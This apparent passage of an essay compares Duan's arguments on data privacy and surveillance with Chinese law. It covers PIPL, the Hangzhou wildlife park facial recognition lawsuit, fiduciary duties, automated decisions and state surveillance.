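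In *数据驱动时代的数据隐私保护* ("Data Privacy Protection in the Data-Driven Era"), Xie Zhengshan (2020) argues that legislators have overestimated people's ability to manage their own privacy. He proposes fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that a trustee owes to the person whose property he manages. Makers of self-driving cars, other providers of smart transport and companies in other data-driven businesses would hold personal data as trustees. Drivers could then trust a carmaker without studying data processing, as patients trust a doctor without studying medicine.

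Xie and Duan chose the same example, and Xie's duties would fill a gap in Duan's social contract by defining what the carmaker owes the driver. The duties would still apply if the consent form were bad, since a trustee should not be able to escape loyalty by getting the client to tap "agree". The obstacle is the business model. In the talk, Duan drew on Shoshana Zuboff, the American author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, who argues that companies such as Google profit from records of behaviour by predicting and influencing their users. A company that earns its money this way cannot be loyal to those users without giving up some income. Xie's proposal would therefore change these companies far more than the word "trustee" suggests, and they would have good reason to resist it.

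The title of Duan's 2024 article on large AI models in finance calls for "responsible and accountable" governance. Both words put the burden on the institution. They suit Xie's approach and Ding's regulators equally well, because a bank can be accountable to its customers, as a trustee would be, or to a government agency that has no contact with them.

Another of Duan's examples shows why a trustee might not be enough. In Hangzhou, he asked whether society could have avoided the tragedy of a woman who leapt from a ride-hailing vehicle because she and the driver did not trust each other. A camera in the vehicle might have reassured her, but it would also record the driver for ten hours a day, and the platform could use the footage to discipline him. As trustee for both, the platform would owe loyalty to two people with opposed interests. Yu Chengfeng (2023), a legal scholar at Beihang University,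 argues in *数字时代隐私权的社会理论重构* ("Reconstructing the Social Theory of the Right to Privacy in the Digital Age") that China should combine protection based on the individual with protection based on society. Here, the passenger and the driver could each hold rights over the footage, while a public rule set how long the platform may keep it and who may watch it.

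## How do Duan's arguments relate to China's data protection laws?

China's data protection laws address Duan's concerns best when a company collects data it does not need or makes people hand it over. They do less about the inferences an institution draws from data it holds lawfully, and they give people outside the government little power to check state surveillance.

### Duan's remarks and the sequence of laws

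In his Hangzhou talk, Duan said the law was unprepared for "possibility management" and self-driving cars, but neither remark concerns a particular statute. The talk apparently dates from 2021, when China passed two major data laws, so he may have been describing the law as it stood before them.

| Date | Law or policy | Duan |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | | Chapter on information rights |
| June 2017 | Cybersecurity Law takes effect | |
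| September 2020 | | Commentary on Suzhou's civility code |
| January 2021 | Civil Code takes effect | |
| 2021, apparently | | Hangzhou talk |
| September 2021 | Data Security Law takes effect | |
| November 2021 | Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) takes effect | |
| June 2022 | | English article on the analysis society |
| December 2022 | "Twenty Data Measures" | |
| March 2024 | | Article on large AI models in finance |
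| June 2025 | Rules on facial recognition take effect | |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law takes effect | |

Legislators published the draft Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) in October 2020, a month after Duan criticized the civility code, so neither that commentary nor the 2008 chapter can be a criticism of the law. His 2022 article came after the law passed, but it calls for boundaries and an "ethical reflection arc", which are ethical demands that a statute might satisfy only in part.

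The Cybersecurity Law already required network operators to obtain consent before collecting personal information. The Civil Code then listed personal information alongside privacy under personality rights, which protect interests such as a person's life, name and reputation. The Data Security Law has less to do with Duan's concerns. Han Kun (2021), a Chinese law firm, notes in *开启数据安全治理新篇章* ("A New Chapter in Data Security Governance") that the law's final version added a category called "national core data", which is important to national security or the economy and which the state manages more strictly. PIPL, by contrast, deals with individuals. According to its official text, it is meant to protect people's rights and interests in their personal information, but also to promote the reasonable use of that information.

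The Twenty Data Measures tend to favour the use of data. Huang (2024), in *Ethical Issues in the Trading of Personal Data*, explains that this policy separates the right to hold data from the rights to process it and to manage products made from it, and so plays down the question of who owns it. Huang would let companies trade non-sensitive personal data, on the grounds that the risks are controllable. Duan's talk gives a reason to doubt this, since harmless-looking records can be used to guess intimate details.

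The amended Cybersecurity Law has an article on AI that calls for better ethical norms and closer monitoring of risks. This is close to what Duan has asked for, but the article states a policy and doesn't give anyone an enforceable right.

### Consent at the wildlife park

The best-known Chinese lawsuit over facial recognition began before PIPL existed. Lao Dongyan (2022), a law professor at Tsinghua University, analyses it in *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析* ("A Legal Analysis of the Judgments in the 'First Facial Recognition Case'"). In April 2019 Guo Bing paid a wildlife park in Hangzhou 1,360 yuan for an annual pass for two. He gave the park his and his wife's names and identity numbers, and the park took photographs and fingerprints.

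The park then decided to admit passholders by facial recognition instead. In July it texted them, asking them to activate the new system. In October it shut down the fingerprint gates and told anyone who had not registered their face that they could not enter normally. Guo sued that month. He asked the court to declare the compulsory fingerprint and face scans invalid, order the park to delete the data, and award him compensation.

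The district court awarded him 678 yuan for his contract losses and 360 yuan for travel. It also ordered the park to delete his facial data, including the photograph from his application, but rejected his other claims. In April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court added an order to delete his fingerprints and left the result otherwise largely unchanged.

Guo spent about a year and a half in litigation and won 1,038 yuan, less than the price of the pass, and the deletion of his data. Neither court stopped the park from requiring other visitors to scan their faces. Lao welcomes the courts' recognition of a right to deletion but argues that they read the law selectively in favour of the industry. She thinks such a judgment neither encourages people to sue nor deters companies.

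PIPL would put Guo in a much stronger position. Under Article 14, consent must be voluntary, explicit and informed, and a company needs new consent if it changes the purpose or method of processing or the kind of data involved. Under Article 16, a company cannot refuse service to someone who withholds consent unless it needs the data to provide the service. The park could hardly have shown that it needed facial data when it had used fingerprints at its gates for months. Facial data is also subject to the stricter rules for sensitive information in Articles 28 and 29, which require sufficient necessity and separate consent.

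The 2025 rules cover what the courts had not addressed. A business may not make facial recognition the only way to verify identity if another method can do the same job, and it must offer a reasonable alternative to people who refuse. The public had been uneasy about the technology for some time. *Not a good look*, a South China Morning Post opinion piece published while the rules were in draft, welcomed the decision by hotels across the country to cut back on face scans.

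These provisions largely address Duan's worry about freedom to refuse, at least where a business has a workable alternative. They only partly address his worry about knowledge, because customers can still agree without reading the terms even when a business must ask again about each new use.

Article 13 also lets organisations process data without consent in several situations, which Huang lists as performing a contract, managing staff under lawful labour rules, carrying out legal duties, responding to emergencies, reporting news, and making reasonable use of information that is already public. Duan never treats consent as the only safeguard, and most of these exceptions are sensible. For example, a company should not need an employee's permission to keep the bank details it uses to pay him. The exception for managing staff would be more troubling if an employer tried to use it to justify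 predicting who is likely to resign.

### Does the law reach guesses about people?

PIPL's definition of personal information is broad enough to include many inferences, although the law does not mention them explicitly. For example, a lender's score for a named customer relates to an identifiable person even if the score is wrong. Article 3 also applies the law to some organisations abroad that analyse or assess the behaviour of people in China, so legislators were evidently concerned with such analysis as well as with data leaks.

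Article 8 is close to Duan's concern about misreading. It requires organisations to ensure the quality of personal information, so that inaccurate or incomplete information does not harm people's rights and interests. Articles 44 to 50 give individuals rights, including the rights to see, copy, correct and delete their information, and to sue if an organisation refuses a request.

Correction works well for a wrong address but badly for a prediction. Suppose a lender estimates from a woman's purchases that she has a 20% chance of missing a payment. She can correct the record of what she bought, but she will struggle to correct the estimate. Even paying on time would not show that it was wrong, because if it was right, about 80 of every 100 such customers would pay on time.

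Deletion rules partly address the "data scars" Duan described in his talk. Under Article 47, an organisation must delete information when it no longer needs it or when the person withdraws consent. But withdrawing consent does not undo earlier processing, and it is less clear what must happen to a score already calculated from the deleted records.

Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and bars companies from using them to charge some customers unreasonably different prices. Han Kun (2021), in *聚光灯下的新篇章* ("A New Chapter in the Spotlight"), points out that the final version strengthened the rules against this practice, which Chinese consumers call "big data killing the familiar" because the victims are often loyal customers. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone, that person may demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated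 means.

The word "solely" matters because a bank can argue that a human made the decision if a loan officer approves each of the software's recommendations with a click. Police can make the same argument when an officer acts on a flag from a camera system. Duan's warning about conjecture applies equally in these cases.

An explanation given to one person can also fail to reveal a pattern that affects thousands. Yang Jian (2022), a legal scholar at Nanjing Normal University, gives an American example in *认真对待个人信息保护的社会结构* ("Taking the Social Structure of Personal Information Protection Seriously"). Broward County in Florida used the COMPAS program to score how likely defendants were to reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, it had labelled 44.9% of the black defendants high-risk, but only 23.5% of the white defendants. No defendant could have discovered this from their own score. PIPL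 requires organisations to assess the impact of automated decisions in advance, but they do this themselves and need not publish the assessment.

### Chen Jinghui on why personal information deserves protection

How far the law should apply to guesses depends on why it protects personal information. Chen Jinghui (2022), a law professor at Renmin University, argues in *隐私的价值独特性* ("The Distinctive Value of Privacy") that privacy is the only ground for protecting it, so he regards PIPL as a privacy law in substance.

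Chen argues mainly against the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1975 that the right to privacy is just a cluster of rights people have over their property and their own persons. Passers-by who hear a couple quarrelling through an open window do not wrong them, but someone who creeps up to a closed window to listen does. Thomson took such cases to show that people can wrong others by how they find something out, but never by knowing it.

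Chen thinks that critics who accept that knowing is never a wrong in itself have already lost the argument. Suppose a man hacks into someone's computer and sees a private photograph. On that view, the hacking is his only offence, and privacy doesn't help explain what he did wrong. Chen therefore argues that knowing can itself do harm. He distinguishes the respect that everyone deserves as a human being from the esteem or contempt that people earn by what they do. As others learn more about someone's life, he says, their judgments of that life wear away the basic respect. Privacy entitles the person to insist that others treat them as a human being first.

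This explains why Duan's "gaze of data" could wrong people even if every record were true. Still, Chen's claim that more knowledge brings less respect is too strong. A doctor may know a patient's worst habits and respect her no less. Respect seems to depend on whether those who know about someone also have power over them and use the knowledge to judge them, which is closer to Duan's concern.

Chen's account also protects less than Duan's argument requires. Chen holds that privacy covers only truths, which leaves out the mislabelled football viewers in Duan's talk. He also holds that drawing conclusions from what people have voluntarily made public does not violate their privacy, even if the conclusions are wrong, provided nobody spreads them. A lender could therefore work out from a customer's public posts that she is ill, keep this to itself and cut her credit without violating her privacy.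 In a footnote, Chen notes that facts such as age, sex and height may need protection once others use them to build a profile, but he does not settle when that happens.

Article 8 of PIPL requires organisations to guard against the harm that false information about a customer can cause, even though such information reveals nothing true about her. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the law is based only on privacy. PIPL protects people from being misjudged as well as exposed, so on this point it is closer to Duan's position than to Chen's.

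### Surveillance by the state

Wang Liming points out that PIPL also covers government bodies unless another law provides otherwise. Under Articles 33 to 37, these bodies must act within their legal powers and handle only the data their duties require. They must usually tell people how they are handling their data, but not if this would hinder their work. That exception makes sense for an officer following a suspect, but it also means that people under observation may never learn enough to use their rights.

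Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only when public security requires them. Operators must put up clear signs, and they may not use the images for anything else without separate consent. This gives a shopper good grounds to object if a mall scans her face to see how often she visits. The article restricts police cameras much less, because the police will cite public security. It also sets no standard of accuracy, so it doesn't address false alarms in mass screening.

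The Henan health codes show how officials' misconduct tends to be corrected. In June 2022, after a public outcry over the depositors' red codes, disciplinary authorities in Zhengzhou punished five officials. Similarly, PIPL leaves it to a higher government body or a data regulator to order an offending agency to correct itself. Duan's "ethical reflection arc" would presumably need a channel that does not depend on the offender's superiors.

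More than half of the people Zhou, Qu and colleagues interviewed about consent under PIPL believed that the government could access their data without explicit consent. This surprised the researchers, but the interviewees were largely right, since Article 13 doesn't require consent when an agency needs the data for its legal duties.

Yang Jian argues that the underlying problem is unequal power. Facial recognition is cheap and works at a distance, so people may not know that a camera has scanned them, and they cannot change their faces afterwards. Yang accepts some inequalities, such as scientists knowing more about programming than other people, but objects when companies use them to extract excessive profits or get around people's rights, or when they give officials power that citizens can no longer control.

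In 2022 Yang Jian put the intelligence of AI at about the level of a bacterium. That comparison is now outdated, but the argument doesn't depend on AI being intelligent. Yang pointed out that the coronavirus caused a global crisis without being intelligent.

Yang Jian's most original argument is that using AI to catch every small offence would conflict with the rule of law. Most people obey most laws without compulsion because they can understand a rule and decide to follow it, and a government that enforced the law this way would stop relying on that ability. Many legal procedures exist to slow officials down. Duan objected that the civility code's scores were pseudoscience, but Yang Jian's argument would apply even to a code that recorded every offence correctly.

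In *Authoritarian Privacy*, Jia (2024) examines why a government with so much surveillance would pass a privacy law. Jia finds the usual explanations of the digital economy, influence abroad and national security incomplete, and argues that China's leaders also use privacy law to strengthen their legitimacy by presenting themselves as the public's protectors against companies and even local governments. If this is right, the central government has good reason to punish a city that misuses health codes, but much less reason to let anyone restrict its own surveillance.

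Yang Jian wants governments and technology companies to regain public trust through continuing public debate, and does not propose any single reform to achieve this. His position resembles the "new social contract" that Duan called for in Hangzhou. Both proposals depend on the public knowing what data the state collects, but under PIPL the state agencies are usually the first to judge whether telling people would interfere with their work.
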